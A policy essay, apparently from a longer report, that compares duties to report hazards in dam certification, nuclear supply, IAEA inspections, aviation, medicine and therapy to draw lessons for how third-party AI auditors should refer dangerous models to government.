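A duty triggered by a factor of safety below 1.3 would have applied in May 2018, eight months before the collapse. The agency could not have made the dam safe in that time, since draining and dismantling such a structure takes years, but it could have ordered Vale to move people out of the mud's path. In November 2019 the agency claimed that Vale had withheld information about problems at the dam, and that the agency could have taken precautions if it had known. But the agency had an interest in blaming Vale.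 It also had only a few dozen inspectors for several hundred mining dams, so a referral might have waited in a queue.

TÜV SÜD might also have avoided the duty by changing the assumptions in its calculation until the result exceeded 1.3. Engineers willing to sign the declaration would presumably have found a way not to contradict it. The duty could have made more difference at Potamos and Tractebel. If prosecutors are right about their role, these firms considered the margin too low and lost the work to a competitor. A rule like section 10A's, under which resigning does not end the duty to report, would have required them to give the agency their figures before they left.

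## Nuclear suppliers and inspectors

The consultancies that apparently refused to certify the Brumadinho dam had no duty to tell the mining agency why. In the American nuclear industry, the directors of a firm that finds a dangerous defect must tell the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can fine a director personally for knowingly failing to report it. International nuclear inspectors have a less direct route. In June 2025 the governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found that Iran had broken its inspection agreement. They took 15 months to report this to the UN Security Council, where Russia and China can veto any action.

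### Who must report a defect

The American duty comes from section 206 of the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. The U.S. Code's *Compliance with safety regulations* (2022) places it on individual directors and responsible officers of firms that build, own, operate or supply parts for a nuclear facility. They must notify the NRC immediately if they obtain information "reasonably indicating" a defect, or a breach of the NRC's rules, that could create a substantial safety hazard.

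The detailed rules, known as Part 21, date from 1977. They define a substantial safety hazard as a loss of safety function that causes a "major reduction in the degree of protection provided to public health and safety", according to eCFR's *Reporting of Defects and Noncompliance*. A reactor whose backup pump would not start in an emergency may have lost a major protection, even though the main pump works and nobody is in danger today.

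Like the crane inspectors' test, this one doesn't require predicting when harm will occur. An AI evaluator could apply it to the safeguards that are supposed to stop a model from helping with a pathogen.

Part 21 can cover inspectors and consultants as well as manufacturers. Its definition of a "basic component" includes safety-related inspection, testing and consulting services associated with a part, "whether these services are performed by the component supplier or others". An outside firm that tests a valve can therefore have the same duty as the company that made it, but a consultant who only reviews the manufacturer's general management systems might not.

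Contracts for basic components must specify that Part 21 applies. As in the FDA's programme, the client therefore knows from the start that the inspector may have to report. Companies that sell ordinary commercial goods are exempt, since a bolt maker may not know that a customer will use its bolts in a reactor. The firm that later checks the bolts and approves them for nuclear use takes on the duty to report instead.

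### From discovery to notification

Suppose a valve maker hires an outside firm to X-ray the welds on valves for a reactor's emergency cooling system. On Monday 1 March 2027, the firm's inspector completes a report showing that some welds are thinner than the contract requires. Under Part 21, this is a deviation, and it becomes a defect if an evaluation shows that it could create a substantial safety hazard. The table assumes that the evaluation shows this and that everyone takes as long as the rules allow.

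| Date in 2027 | Step | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 1 March | The inspector completes the report, which counts as discovery | The 60 days for evaluation start |
| Friday 30 April | The firm finishes its evaluation | 60 days after discovery |
| Friday 7 May | A director or responsible officer learns the result | Five working days after the evaluation |
| Sunday 9 May | The director notifies the NRC by fax or telephone | Two days after learning the result |
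| Sunday 6 June | The director sends a written report | 30 days after learning the result |

The NRC might hear nothing for 69 days, which would be far too long for the AI auditor in the opening example. But unlike the FRONTIER Act, Part 21 limits the time for the evaluation. If the firm cannot finish in 60 days, it must send the NRC an interim report that describes the deviation and states when the evaluation will be complete. An AI version could allow a week to repeat an alarming test and then require an interim report, even if the auditor was still unsure.

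Under Part 21, the 60 days start at discovery, which means the completion of the document that first identifies the problem. This is a weak point, because the period never starts if an inspector doesn't write up the thin welds. Once the firm has evaluated a deviation, however, it must keep the evaluation for five years, even if it found no hazard. The NRC may inspect the evaluation and can see whether the firm dismissed a problem too easily.

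The director's written report must include the nature of the hazard, the number and location of the affected parts, the planned repairs and any advice to customers. The same batch of valves may have gone to several plants, so the NRC needs to know which ones. The FRONTIER Act has no such list, so officials who receive a referral under it might have to ask which other models share the dangerous capability.

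Part 21 also limits duplicate reports. A director need not notify the NRC if she actually knows that it has already received written notice of the defect, but she cannot simply assume that the manufacturer has reported it. A plant operator can satisfy the rule through its ordinary event reports.

### When the supplier cannot judge the hazard

The X-ray firm may be able to measure a weld without knowing how much pressure the valve must withstand at a particular plant. If it decides that it cannot evaluate the hazard, it has five working days to inform the buyers or the affected plant operators, who must then evaluate it themselves. The NRC added a time limit for passing on this information in 1991, according to its *Information Notice No. 91-76* (1991).

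This sends the question to someone who knows more about the plant but may also lose more if the answer is bad. The valve maker would have to replace its valves, and the plant operator might have to shut down the reactor. Both have their own duties under Part 21, and officials can inspect their evaluations, so neither can safely ignore the firm's message. The NRC may still have to wait while they consider it.

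The arrangement would work less well for AI, because the developer probably knows no more than the auditor about whether anyone plans to misuse a model. An AI rule should therefore let the auditor refer the unresolved question to the government as well as the client.

People the duty does not cover may still contact the NRC about a suspected defect. Its operations center takes calls 24 hours a day, and the agency withholds the caller's identity as far as the law allows. By contrast, the FRONTIER Act's public channel covers only incidents.

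### Personal penalties for silence

A director or responsible officer who "knowingly and consciously" fails to notify the NRC faces a civil penalty, whose size depends on the Atomic Energy Act. A responsible officer is the firm's president, a vice-president or another person with executive authority over the work. The officer may ask a colleague to notify the NRC but remains responsible if the colleague forgets. Wilful violations can also lead to criminal prosecution.

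Personal liability can deter silence with a much smaller fine, because a director usually receives only part of what the firm gains. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a firm would keep a $5 million contract by staying silent, that its vice-president's bonus would rise by $50,000 as a result, and that the chance of getting caught is 10%. A fine on the firm would have to exceed $50 million to make silence unprofitable, and many audit firms couldn't pay that. A fine on the vice-president would only have to exceed $500,000.

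A personal fine also leaves the firm in business, so officials could impose it more readily than the loss of a licence, which is the only penalty for auditors in the FRONTIER Act. Congress could apply the fine to the lead partner who signs each assessment report.

The knowledge requirement gives directors a reason to avoid finding out about problems. Part 21 counters this by requiring procedures that bring evaluations that find problems to a director's attention. Firms must also post section 206 in a conspicuous place, with either the regulations and the firm's procedures or a notice naming the person who receives reports. Once an engineer has sent that person a dated memo, a director will find it harder to claim ignorance. But a director who fears a personal fine may report weak suspicions, as banks do, and qualified people may refuse the job. The second risk matters more for AI, which already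 has few qualified auditors.

Fewer suppliers may have this duty in future. In July 2026 the NRC proposed 17 changes to its licensing rules, according to Power Magazine. One is an alternative quality standard that would remove NRC oversight of some suppliers, according to the American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp*. Part 21 defines basic components partly by whether the manufacturer followed the existing standard, so a supplier that used the alternative might not have the duty unless the NRC also amended the definition.

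### How a finding about Iran reaches the Security Council

The IAEA checks that countries without nuclear weapons do not divert nuclear material to make them. Each country signs a safeguards agreement, declares its material and admits inspectors. Unlike a company that hires a private auditor, a country cannot replace the IAEA with a more lenient inspector. IAEA inspectors are free of the commercial pressure behind many of the failures in other fields, but they depend on governments to act on what they find.

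Under Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute, inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the 35-country Board of Governors. The Board must report any non-compliance it finds to the agency's members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly. The article sets no deadline, and the Board has treated the timing as its own choice.

On 24 September 2005, the IAEA's Board of Governors found that Iran's breaches constituted non-compliance, by 22 votes to one with 12 abstentions, according to the agency's *Board of Governors Vote Tally* (2005). An IAEA report had set out these breaches in 2003, so most of the delay in reporting Iran to the Security Council came before the finding. The resolution postponed a decision on the "timing and content" of the report to the Council, and the Board sent it in February 2006.

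According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Security Council responded by requiring Iran to halt certain nuclear activities, and imposed sanctions when Iran refused. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) lists six resolutions on Iran between 2006 and 2010. The referral therefore had consequences, though it did not end the dispute. A nuclear deal in 2015 lifted the UN sanctions, which returned in 2025 after diplomacy failed.

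### Fifteen months between the finding and the referral

The finding of June 2025 concerned uranium traces at places Iran had never declared. The IAEA Board's resolution, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), names three such locations and links them to a secret nuclear programme that ran until the early 2000s. Inspectors could not tell whether the material had been used up, mixed with declared material or kept outside their control. Nineteen of the 35 Board members voted for the resolution, according to The Asia Business Daily's *IAEA Adopts Resolution on Iran's Failure to Fulfill Nuclear Inspection Obligations*.

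The Board agreed that the matter fell within the Security Council's competence, but again put off deciding the "timing and content" of its report. It then held the report back at four more meetings.

| Date | The Board's decision | Around the same time |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | Finds non-compliance but postpones the report | Israel starts bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day |
| September 2025 | Postpones the report | UN sanctions on Iran return |
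| November 2025 | Demands information about enriched uranium, without a referral | Iran cancels an agreement on resuming inspections |
| March 2026 | Postpones the report | A new war has begun on 28 February |
| 10 June 2026 | Regrets a year without a remedy, without a referral | The United States is in talks with Iran |
| 9 September 2026 | Refers Iran by 23 votes to three, with eight abstentions | Russia and China veto a resolution on Iran sanctions eight days later |

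The order of these events is weak evidence of what caused them. Israel presumably did not plan its bombing campaign in the day after the Board's vote. The finding may have helped Israel justify an attack it had already prepared, but the timing alone does not show that. The veto of 17 September may not have been a response to the referral either. Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026) reports that the vote concerned an expert panel whose mandate was due to expire on 26 September, so the Council had reason to vote regardless of the referral.

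Iran announced in June 2025 that it would expand enrichment in retaliation for the finding. Davenport (2025), in *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, reports that the November resolution prompted Iran to cancel its agreement on resuming inspections at the bombed sites. So the Board had reason to fear that inspectors would lose access if it pressed Iran.

The strikes had a larger effect, because Iran then suspended cooperation and has kept inspectors away from the bombed sites, which created a second dispute. Before the attacks, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%. That is enough for ten nuclear weapons if Iran enriched it further, according to a Reuters report carried in The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. The agency can no longer verify how much is left.

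Iran's foreign ministry argues that the attacks caused the supposed violations, according to bne IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026). This is a serious response to the complaint about access, because inspectors cannot easily work at bombed sites during a war. But it doesn't explain the original finding of uranium traces, which had gone unexplained for years before the first strike.

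### Delay, bargaining and political use

By September 2026 the United States, Britain, France and Germany were telling the Board's other members that the Statute required it to report Iran, and that more than a year of patience had not improved Iran's cooperation (UK government, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran*, 2026). But the same four governments had backed the June 2025 resolution that postponed the report, and at the time they presented the finding as an opportunity for Iran (UK government, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran*, 2025).

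The threat of a referral can be useful in negotiations until the Board carries it out. The Board also had Washington's negotiations with Tehran to protect. Dawn's *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran report uranium stocks* (2026) noted that even the June 2026 resolution, which stopped short of a referral, could complicate them. By contrast, a valve inspector under Part 21 has no discretion to hold back a report on a weak weld to get better terms from the manufacturer.

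The politics also made the referral, and the 2025 finding behind it, easier for Iran and its allies to dismiss. The United States co-sponsored the resolution while at war with Iran, and Iran's envoy called it a "political tool" that had ruined confidence in the agency's impartiality, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The evidence for the finding came from inspectors and predated the war, so the sponsors' motives do not make the finding wrong.

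An immediate referral to the Security Council in June 2025 would probably have changed little. It could hardly have stopped an attack that began the next day, and Russia and China could already veto new measures. The permanent members had been willing to let measures against Iran pass in 2006, but they no longer agreed. The Council did not lack information either. The Director General told it about the attack on 13 June 2025, according to a later IAEA report, and after the November resolution it also received the agency's regular reports on Iran.

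The referral at least put the dispute before the Council again. At a Council meeting in October 2026, Director General Rafael Grossi asked Iran for immediate access, as Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports.

### Why inspectors should not decide on coercion

There is a good case for putting a political body between the inspectors and the Security Council. Mohamed ElBaradei, the Director General in 2005, explained the division of work in *Press Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei on Iran*. He had reported that Iran was in breach of its obligations, but "it is for the Board to make the judgement" whether that amounted to non-compliance. He added that the timing of a referral depended on negotiations and on Iran's cooperation.

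An inspector can judge whether uranium particles match a country's declarations, but has no special ability to judge whether sanctions would make the country cooperate or expel the inspectors, or whether they would make war more likely. Governments have to live with these consequences and can answer for them to their citizens. If a technical finding automatically brought sanctions, states would also press inspectors harder to soften it, and an inspector who feared starting a war might soften it even without pressure.

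This defence justifies political control over the response, but it is a much weaker reason to let the same politicians delay the report itself. The Board could send each finding to the Security Council within a few days and advise it to wait, and the Council would remain free to do nothing. Under Part 21, the NRC likewise receives the notice first and then decides how to respond.

The FRONTIER Act would already keep the two steps apart for AI, since the auditor's referral would go straight to the Secretary of Commerce without a vote by anyone else. The Secretary is a political appointee and could still ignore the referral for the kinds of reasons that delayed the Iran report, such as a trade negotiation or the developer's importance to the economy. Requiring the Secretary to answer each referral in writing within a few days would make the decision harder to postpone while leaving it in the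 Secretary's hands.

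## Aviation: reporting hazards without prosecuting the reporter

American nuclear law threatens directors with fines if they fail to report hazards. Aviation relies more on a promise that people who report their own honest mistakes will usually escape punishment. Regulators keep that promise by separating safety reports from police work, so aviation offers the best evidence on whether an AI auditor's referral should go to law enforcement. The evidence mostly favours sending it to a safety agency instead. But the Boeing 737 MAX crashes and the loss of Germanwings flight 9525 show that an agency still learns too little if the people who see a danger have no duty to report it.

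### Why American pilots report to NASA

In December 1974 an airliner hit a mountain in Virginia. Another airline's crew had nearly hit the same mountain six weeks earlier, but that airline had warned only its own pilots. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme because the crash investigation revealed how little safety information people shared, according to AOPA's *NASA ASRS Reports*, a guide from an American pilots' association.

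The FAA also punishes pilots, which made it poorly suited to receive the reports. Within four months of starting the programme in April 1975, it arranged for the reports to go instead to NASA, the space agency, which has no power over pilots' licences.

FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the rules. Suppose a pilot misreads an instruction and climbs to the wrong altitude. She sends NASA a report, and NASA returns the strip bearing her name as a receipt, normally without keeping a copy. NASA then deletes anything else that could identify her or the other people involved. The FAA may not ask for the report or use it against her. If the FAA learns of the mistake in another way, it can still record a violation, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence if:

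- she sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of when she should have noticed it;
- the violation was inadvertent and did not show that she was unqualified to fly;
- the FAA had not found her in violation in the previous five years;
- the case did not involve a crime or an accident.

NASA sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and reports of accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents. The FAA also receives both kinds of report, and NASA does not remove the reporter's name from them. The rules do not explain these exceptions, but the reasons are fairly clear. Without the exception for crimes, a smuggler could gain protection by filing a report. After an accident, investigators will find out who was flying anyway, so promising anonymity would gain them little.

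The promise seems to work. By 2012 the system had received a million reports in 36 years and was getting more than 60,000 a year, according to the business aviation group NBAA (2012). The system's director said it had never revealed a reporter's identity, and the FAA repeated this in 2021. The director also credited the reports with leading to the "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans unnecessary conversation during critical parts of a flight.

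NASA's reporting system finds patterns better than it handles emergencies. NASA's *Aviation Safety Reporting System* (2017) describes the system as a way to detect "weak" signals, not as a whistleblowing or enforcement system. Fewer than 20% of the reports enter its database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*. NASA does alert the FAA promptly to urgent hazards, after removing the names. An alert without names is enough if a runway sign confuses pilots, because the FAA only needs to know which sign. An official who may have to halt an AI model needs to know which model, and the developer could then easily guess which of its few auditors had reported it.

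The waiver of penalties would transfer better. A rule like the FAA's would let an AI audit firm keep its licence after referring a model it had wrongly approved, if the error was inadvertent and the firm reported the problem promptly.

### Europe's duty to report

The European Union made much of this reporting compulsory with Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015. The duty covers pilots, air traffic controllers, people who design, build or maintain aircraft, and some airport and ground staff. It also covers anyone who signs a certificate confirming that an aircraft remains airworthy, so a private inspector can have a personal duty to report.

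These people must report any listed event that may pose a significant risk to aviation safety. They must do so within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, normally to their employer, which then has another 72 hours to tell the authority. If the employer's analysis identifies a safety risk, the preliminary results are due within 30 days and the final results normally within three months.

An engineer who finds a cracked part therefore can't delay the report until she has worked out how dangerous the crack is, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let an AI auditor finish her analysis first. The European rule is weaker in that it sends most reports through the employer, which could play down a problem before the authority hears of it.

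The regulation protects reporters under a principle called just culture, which separates honest mistakes from gross negligence and deliberate wrongdoing. Employers may not punish staff for what they report. Governments must not bring proceedings over unpremeditated or inadvertent violations they learn about only through a report. The protection does not cover wilful misconduct. It also does not cover a manifest and serious disregard of an obvious risk, combined with a profound failure of professional responsibility, if this causes foreseeable damage or seriously compromises safety.

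National criminal law still takes precedence, so a European pilot who reports a hazard cannot be certain she won't be prosecuted. The regulation requires safety and judicial authorities to agree in advance how they will balance justice against the need to encourage reporting. It is worth making this agreement before a disaster, while there is no pressure to arrest anyone.

### When the FBI takes over

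The NTSB's investigation of an air accident normally has priority over any other federal investigation. Other agencies can take part in the investigation, but not in the NTSB's finding of probable cause. Under an exception that Congress added to *Title 49* of the U.S. Code in 2000, the NTSB must give priority to the FBI if the Attorney General, after consulting the NTSB's chair, determines that circumstances "reasonably indicate" that an intentional criminal act may have caused the accident. The NTSB may continue its own investigation.

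The threshold for preserving evidence is lower. If a federal law enforcement agency suspects an intentional crime and tells the NTSB, the NTSB must preserve the evidence. This lets safety investigators start work without losing evidence that a later prosecution might need.

The FBI does not take charge of an investigation because of negligence, even if many people died. Prosecutors can still investigate negligence, but a mechanic who forgot to tighten a bolt will usually deal first with investigators who are trying to learn why it happened.

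The same division would suit AI. An auditor who finds that a model gives dangerous help with a pathogen has found a hazard, and the Commerce Department needs her cooperation to understand it. If she finds that a manager falsified the tests, or that a customer is planning an attack, the department should tell the FBI immediately. The FRONTIER Act fits this approach by changing the recipient of referrals from the Attorney General to the Secretary of Commerce, although state attorneys general who opt in would also receive them. Company lawyers may therefore still advise staff to say as little as possible to the auditor. Congress could reduce that risk by barring prosecutors from using a referral to punish inadvertent violations.

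### Boeing's authorized representatives

The FAA has too few engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it lets qualified employees of the manufacturer do much of the checking on its behalf. At Boeing, these employees, called authorized representatives, judged whether designs met the FAA's rules while Boeing paid and supervised them.

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor repeatedly triggered MCAS, new software that pushed the plane's nose down. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, examined why the Boeing employees authorized to represent the FAA had not told the agency about the danger.

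In 2013 one of these representatives agreed to a plan to play down MCAS as a new function, because Boeing feared that a new function would mean higher costs, more scrutiny and more pilot training. In 2016 another raised concerns within Boeing about repeated activation of MCAS and faulty sensor data. Boeing did not make adequate changes, and the representative did not tell the FAA. The investigators found several cases in which representatives failed to pass on important safety information "because there was no requirement to do so".

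The representatives also lacked a good way to raise concerns with the FAA. Before 2005, the FAA appointed representatives individually, and they dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. Under the programme the FAA adopted that year, Boeing chose and managed its own representatives, and managers and advisers handled much of their communication with the FAA. This was meant to spare FAA engineers from having to answer too many questions. An international panel that reviewed the certification found that the arrangement kept concerns from being communicated freely.

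The FAA's Boeing oversight office had about 45 staff, 24 of them engineers, to oversee about 1,500 representatives. Even so, the FAA increased the number of 737 MAX certification tasks it delegated to Boeing from 28 of 87 in 2013 to 79 of 91 by November 2016.

That month Boeing surveyed its representatives. Of those who answered, 39% said they had experienced "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey does not show how often pressure changed a decision, but a representative who was afraid to tell Boeing about pressure would probably have found it hard to go to the regulator.

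A duty to tell the FAA about unresolved safety concerns might have prevented the crashes. Staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure concluded that FAA specialists who knew the details of MCAS would probably have realised that it could overpower the plane's other controls. A duty limited to imminent danger would have been less useful, because in 2016 the plane was not yet carrying passengers and the representative had raised a concern but had not proved a fatal defect.

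Reports to the FAA could also fail. In at least two cases, involving the 737 MAX's rudder cables and lightning protection on the 787, FAA managers sided with Boeing against their own technical experts. In a later survey of the FAA's safety staff, 56% of respondents in the certification branch thought outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. Only a quarter of the staff responded, and unhappy employees may have been more likely to respond, but the two cases suggest their complaint had a basis.

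The Justice Department did not charge Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA over MCAS until January 2021, almost two years after the second crash. Boeing admitted misleading the agency and avoided a trial through a settlement. The next year a jury acquitted a former Boeing technical pilot of related charges. Prosecutors can punish a company for hiding a hazard, but the FAA needed the information about MCAS in 2016.

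### What Congress changed in 2020

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA must now approve the representatives whom large manufacturers choose, and neither the FAA nor the company may forbid a representative to talk to FAA staff. Supervisors who interfere with a representative's work face civil penalties. Representatives must report interference to a designated office at the company, which must investigate and inform the FAA.

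The act also requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that, like MCAS, can move an aircraft's controls without a pilot's command. It gave manufacturers' employees federal whistleblower protection.

So Congress gave the company a duty to disclose and let the company's representatives speak freely with the regulator, but it did not give representatives a general duty to report every hazard. The FRONTIER Act does not guarantee AI auditors a similar channel, which would let them consult a government specialist about an alarming but uncertain result. The company's power over its representatives has been harder to remove. In February 2024 an expert panel created by the aviation law found that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that retaliation could still occur through decisions about pay and layoffs.

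### What the Germanwings co-pilot's doctors knew

On 24 March 2015, the co-pilot of Germanwings flight 9525 locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew the plane into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau, reconstructed the co-pilot's medical history.

| Date | What the doctors did |
|---|---|
| 2009 | A psychiatrist treated him for severe depression, which had involved suicidal thoughts, and declared him healthy in July |
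| July 2009 | Lufthansa's medical centre cleared him to fly, on condition that any relapse would invalidate his certificate |
| July 2014 | The centre renewed his certificate for the last time, having noticed no problem |
| December 2014 | Eye specialists examined him for impaired vision and found no physical cause |
| 17 February 2015 | A private doctor diagnosed psychosomatic and anxiety disorders and referred him for psychiatric treatment |
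| 24 February 2015 | His psychiatrist prescribed an antidepressant |
| 10 March 2015 | The private doctor suspected psychosis and referred him to a psychiatric hospital |
| 12 March 2015 | The same doctor signed him off work for 19 days |
| 16 March 2015 | His psychiatrist prescribed another antidepressant and a sleeping pill |
| 18 March 2015 | A different doctor signed him off work for five days |

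The co-pilot's 19-day sick note covered the day of the crash, but he never gave it to Germanwings. The doctor had in effect declared him unfit to work and relied on him to tell the airline. The co-pilot also broke European rules by not consulting an aviation doctor when he began the medication. This is an extreme example of a weakness in client-first reporting, because the co-pilot posed the danger and was also the only person with a duty to report it.

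He had financial reasons to hide his illness. He had borrowed about €41,000 for his training, and his insurance would have made a one-time payment of €58,799 if he became permanently unfit to fly. In December 2014 he wrote that the condition attached to his certificate was making it hard to get more cover.

His doctors probably knew that he was a pilot, according to the BEA, but none of them told an authority. Nobody knows exactly why, because they exercised their right to refuse interviews. They had good reason for caution, since under German law a doctor who unlawfully revealed a patient's secret could go to prison for up to a year. Another provision excused disclosure when it was the only way to avert an imminent danger, but no law required it.

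A doctor who suspected psychosis on 10 March would have had to judge alone whether the danger was imminent. The records show no sign that the co-pilot had told anyone about a plan to crash a plane, and the doctor may have believed that hospital treatment would deal with the risk. The doctor could have been prosecuted for wrongly disclosing the danger, but faced no comparable legal risk for staying silent. The Christian Science Monitor's *Airlines need new rules on mental health, Germanwings inquiry says* reports that investigators thought the lack of clear German guidelines on when public safety outweighs privacy may have contributed to the crash.

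Britain's General Medical Council gave firmer guidance. It told doctors to inform an appropriate authority promptly if a patient's refusal to consent left others exposed to a sufficiently serious risk. This was an ethical obligation, and a doctor who persistently ignored the guidance could lose the right to practise. Doctors mostly used the guidance to report unsafe drivers.

### What the investigators recommended and what changed

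The French investigators asked the European Commission for clear rules requiring healthcare providers to tell the authorities about patients who threaten flight safety, according to Agence Europe's *BEA calls for controlled lifting of medical confidentiality* (2016). They also wanted regular medical follow-up for some pilots, according to The Regulatory Review's *What Should Regulators Do About Pilot Depression?* (2016). Euronews' *Germanwings crash BEA calls for less medical secrecy for pilots* (2016) reports that they called for help for pilots who fear losing their licences.

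They favoured closer checks on pilots with a history of mental illness over extensive psychiatric tests for every pilot. The specialists they consulted thought that nobody could predict the onset of sudden psychosis and that a patient could hide an illness during an examination.

Doctors and pilots had reservations about the proposed duty. The bureau's director, Rémi Jouty, acknowledged that German and French doctors were "very attached to this notion of medical secrecy", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Should pilots have to go through tougher medical screenings?*. HuffPost's *Doctor Urged Psychiatric Treatment For Germanwings Co-Pilot 2 Weeks Before Crash* reports that Germany's pilots' union wanted strict data protection rules to accompany any change.

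Germany and the EU mostly chose other measures. In 2016 Germany introduced random checks of pilots for alcohol, drugs and medicines. It also created a medical database for its aviation authority, which had previously received examination results without pilots' names. EU rules adopted in 2018 and in effect since February 2021 require airlines to assess pilots psychologically before they start flying passengers and to give them access to a support programme. The rules also introduced random alcohol tests.

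None of these reforms requires an ordinary doctor to report a dangerous pilot. The database helps examiners check a pilot's earlier examinations, but it might not include a private doctor's suspicion of psychosis. A German doctor in the same position today would still be allowed, but not required, to speak in an emergency.

### How many pilots avoid doctors

The main objection to a duty is that pilots would stop seeking help, and many already avoid it. *Healthcare Avoidance in Aircraft Pilots Due to Concern for Aeromedical Certificate Loss* (Hoffman et al., 2022) reports an anonymous online survey of 3,765 American pilots. Of these, 56.1% had at some time avoided healthcare because they feared losing the medical certificate they need to fly, 45.7% had sought informal medical advice instead, and 26.8% had withheld or misrepresented information on a health questionnaire. A companion paper on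 264 military pilots found that 72% had avoided care.

The pilots chose to take part, so those with a grievance about the medical rules may be over-represented. The researchers also defined avoidance broadly enough to include a pilot who once asked a friend about a sore knee, who poses much less danger than one who hides a psychosis. The figures show that the fear is common, but not how many dangerously ill pilots are flying.

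*Airplane Pilot Mental Health and Suicidal Thoughts* (Wu et al., 2016), an earlier anonymous online survey of pilots from many countries, gives some idea of how much illness pilots could be hiding. Of the 1,848 airline pilots who completed its depression questions, 12.6% met the threshold for depression, and 4.1% of participants reported suicidal thoughts in the previous two weeks. Very few people with such thoughts would harm passengers, so a duty to report all of them would ground many safe pilots and deter many more from getting treatment.

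American policy has moved towards reducing the consequences pilots face for disclosing health conditions. In April 2024 an FAA advisory committee recommended creating a non-punitive way for pilots to disclose conditions they had hidden, and reducing how much ordinary talk therapy they must report.

### Whether doctors should have to report

A duty to report would have clearly required the doctor who suspected psychosis two weeks before the crash to report the co-pilot. But the co-pilot might then have avoided that doctor. Whether such a duty makes flying safer depends on how many pilots it deters from seeking care and how many would have stopped flying anyway.

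Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 pilots are dangerously ill and 60 of them see a doctor. Given treatment and sick leave, 48 of the 60 choose to stop flying, which leaves 52 dangerously ill pilots still flying. If doctors had to report all such patients and the authority grounded them, the other 12 would stop too. But if the reporting duty scared more than 12 of the 60 away from doctors, and they kept flying, more than 52 dangerously ill pilots would be flying.

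More generally, let *k* be the share of these patients who stop flying without a report, and *d* the share whom a duty would deter from seeking care. If doctors report every case they see, the duty helps only when

*d* < 1 − *k*.

If *k* is 80%, as in the example, the duty does harm if it deters more than 20% of patients. If only 20% would stop flying voluntarily, the duty does harm only if it deters more than 80%. The case for a duty is therefore strongest for illnesses such as psychosis, which can stop patients from recognising that they are unfit to fly, and weakest for mild depression, where most patients can follow advice.

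Hoffman and colleagues' survey measured how pilots respond to the existing risk of losing a certificate. It did not measure how many more would avoid care if doctors had to report them, so it does not give a value for *d*. It does show that the deterrent effect could be large.

A numerical threshold for reporting would be hard to use. Some European authorities let a pilot fly if the yearly chance of sudden incapacity is no more than 1%, because a second pilot can normally take over. BEA pointed out that a second pilot may be unable to stop a colleague from deliberately crashing the plane, and suggested a limit of 0.01% for that kind of risk. But it admitted that this limit might be difficult to meet, and no family doctor could tell a 0.01% risk from a 1% one. A doctor can much more easily recognise that a working pilot may have psychosis and needs hospital treatment.

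A narrow duty of that kind seems justified. A doctor who suspects a listed severe condition in a patient who currently flies would have to notify the aviation authority's medical staff, rather than the police or the airline. The doctor could report only that the pilot needs an examination before flying again, which would keep the diagnosis private at first. Protecting doctors from prosecution and lawsuits would remove their main reason for silence, and better insurance against losing a licence would give pilots less reason to hide a condition.

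## Therapists and lawyers: breaking confidentiality to prevent a death

In most American states, a therapist who concludes that a patient is seriously likely to attack someone must take steps to prevent it. The Germanwings co-pilot's doctors had no such duty. Lawyers who expect a death are usually allowed, but not required, to disclose what they know. Both professions depend on what people tell them in private, so they are the hardest test of the objection that a duty to report makes people stop talking. The best-known study found that the therapists' duty raised homicides by 5%, though there are good reasons to doubt that figure. The objection is also weaker for auditors who can examine a client's product for themselves.

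### The killing of Tatiana Tarasoff

In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, told his therapist that he was going to kill a young woman when she returned from a summer in Brazil. He didn't name her, but she was easily identifiable as Tatiana Tarasoff. The Supreme Court of California's *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976) recounts what happened next, as alleged in her parents' complaint. The therapist, Lawrence Moore, decided with two psychiatrists that a mental hospital should hold Poddar for observation, and asked the campus police for help. Officers detained Poddar but released him because he seemed rational and promised to stay away from Tarasoff. The head of the psychiatry department then told staff to destroy Moore's notes and take no further action to confine Poddar. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents. Poddar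 killed her on 27 October, shortly after she came home.

Moore had told an authority that could act, which is what a referral duty normally requires. The parents still sued, and in July 1976 the court allowed their case against the therapists to continue. It held that a therapist must use "reasonable care to protect the intended victim", which may mean warning her as well as telling the police. State law shielded the therapists from liability for failing to confine Poddar, so the claim concerned only their failure to warn. The court did not decide whether they had been negligent.

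The police, by contrast, had no duty to warn Tarasoff, because they had no special relationship with her or with Poddar. The authority that received the report could therefore drop the matter without legal consequences, as the Secretary of Commerce could under the FRONTIER Act. If an AI auditor's referral led to no action, the auditor could seldom do what the court expected of Moore, because there is no identifiable victim to warn when a model helps with a pathogen.

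### The majority and the dissent

American law does not normally require people to warn others about somebody else's dangerous behaviour, but it makes an exception for special relationships. Courts had already held doctors liable for failing to warn a patient's family about a contagious disease, and the majority applied the same principle to violence.

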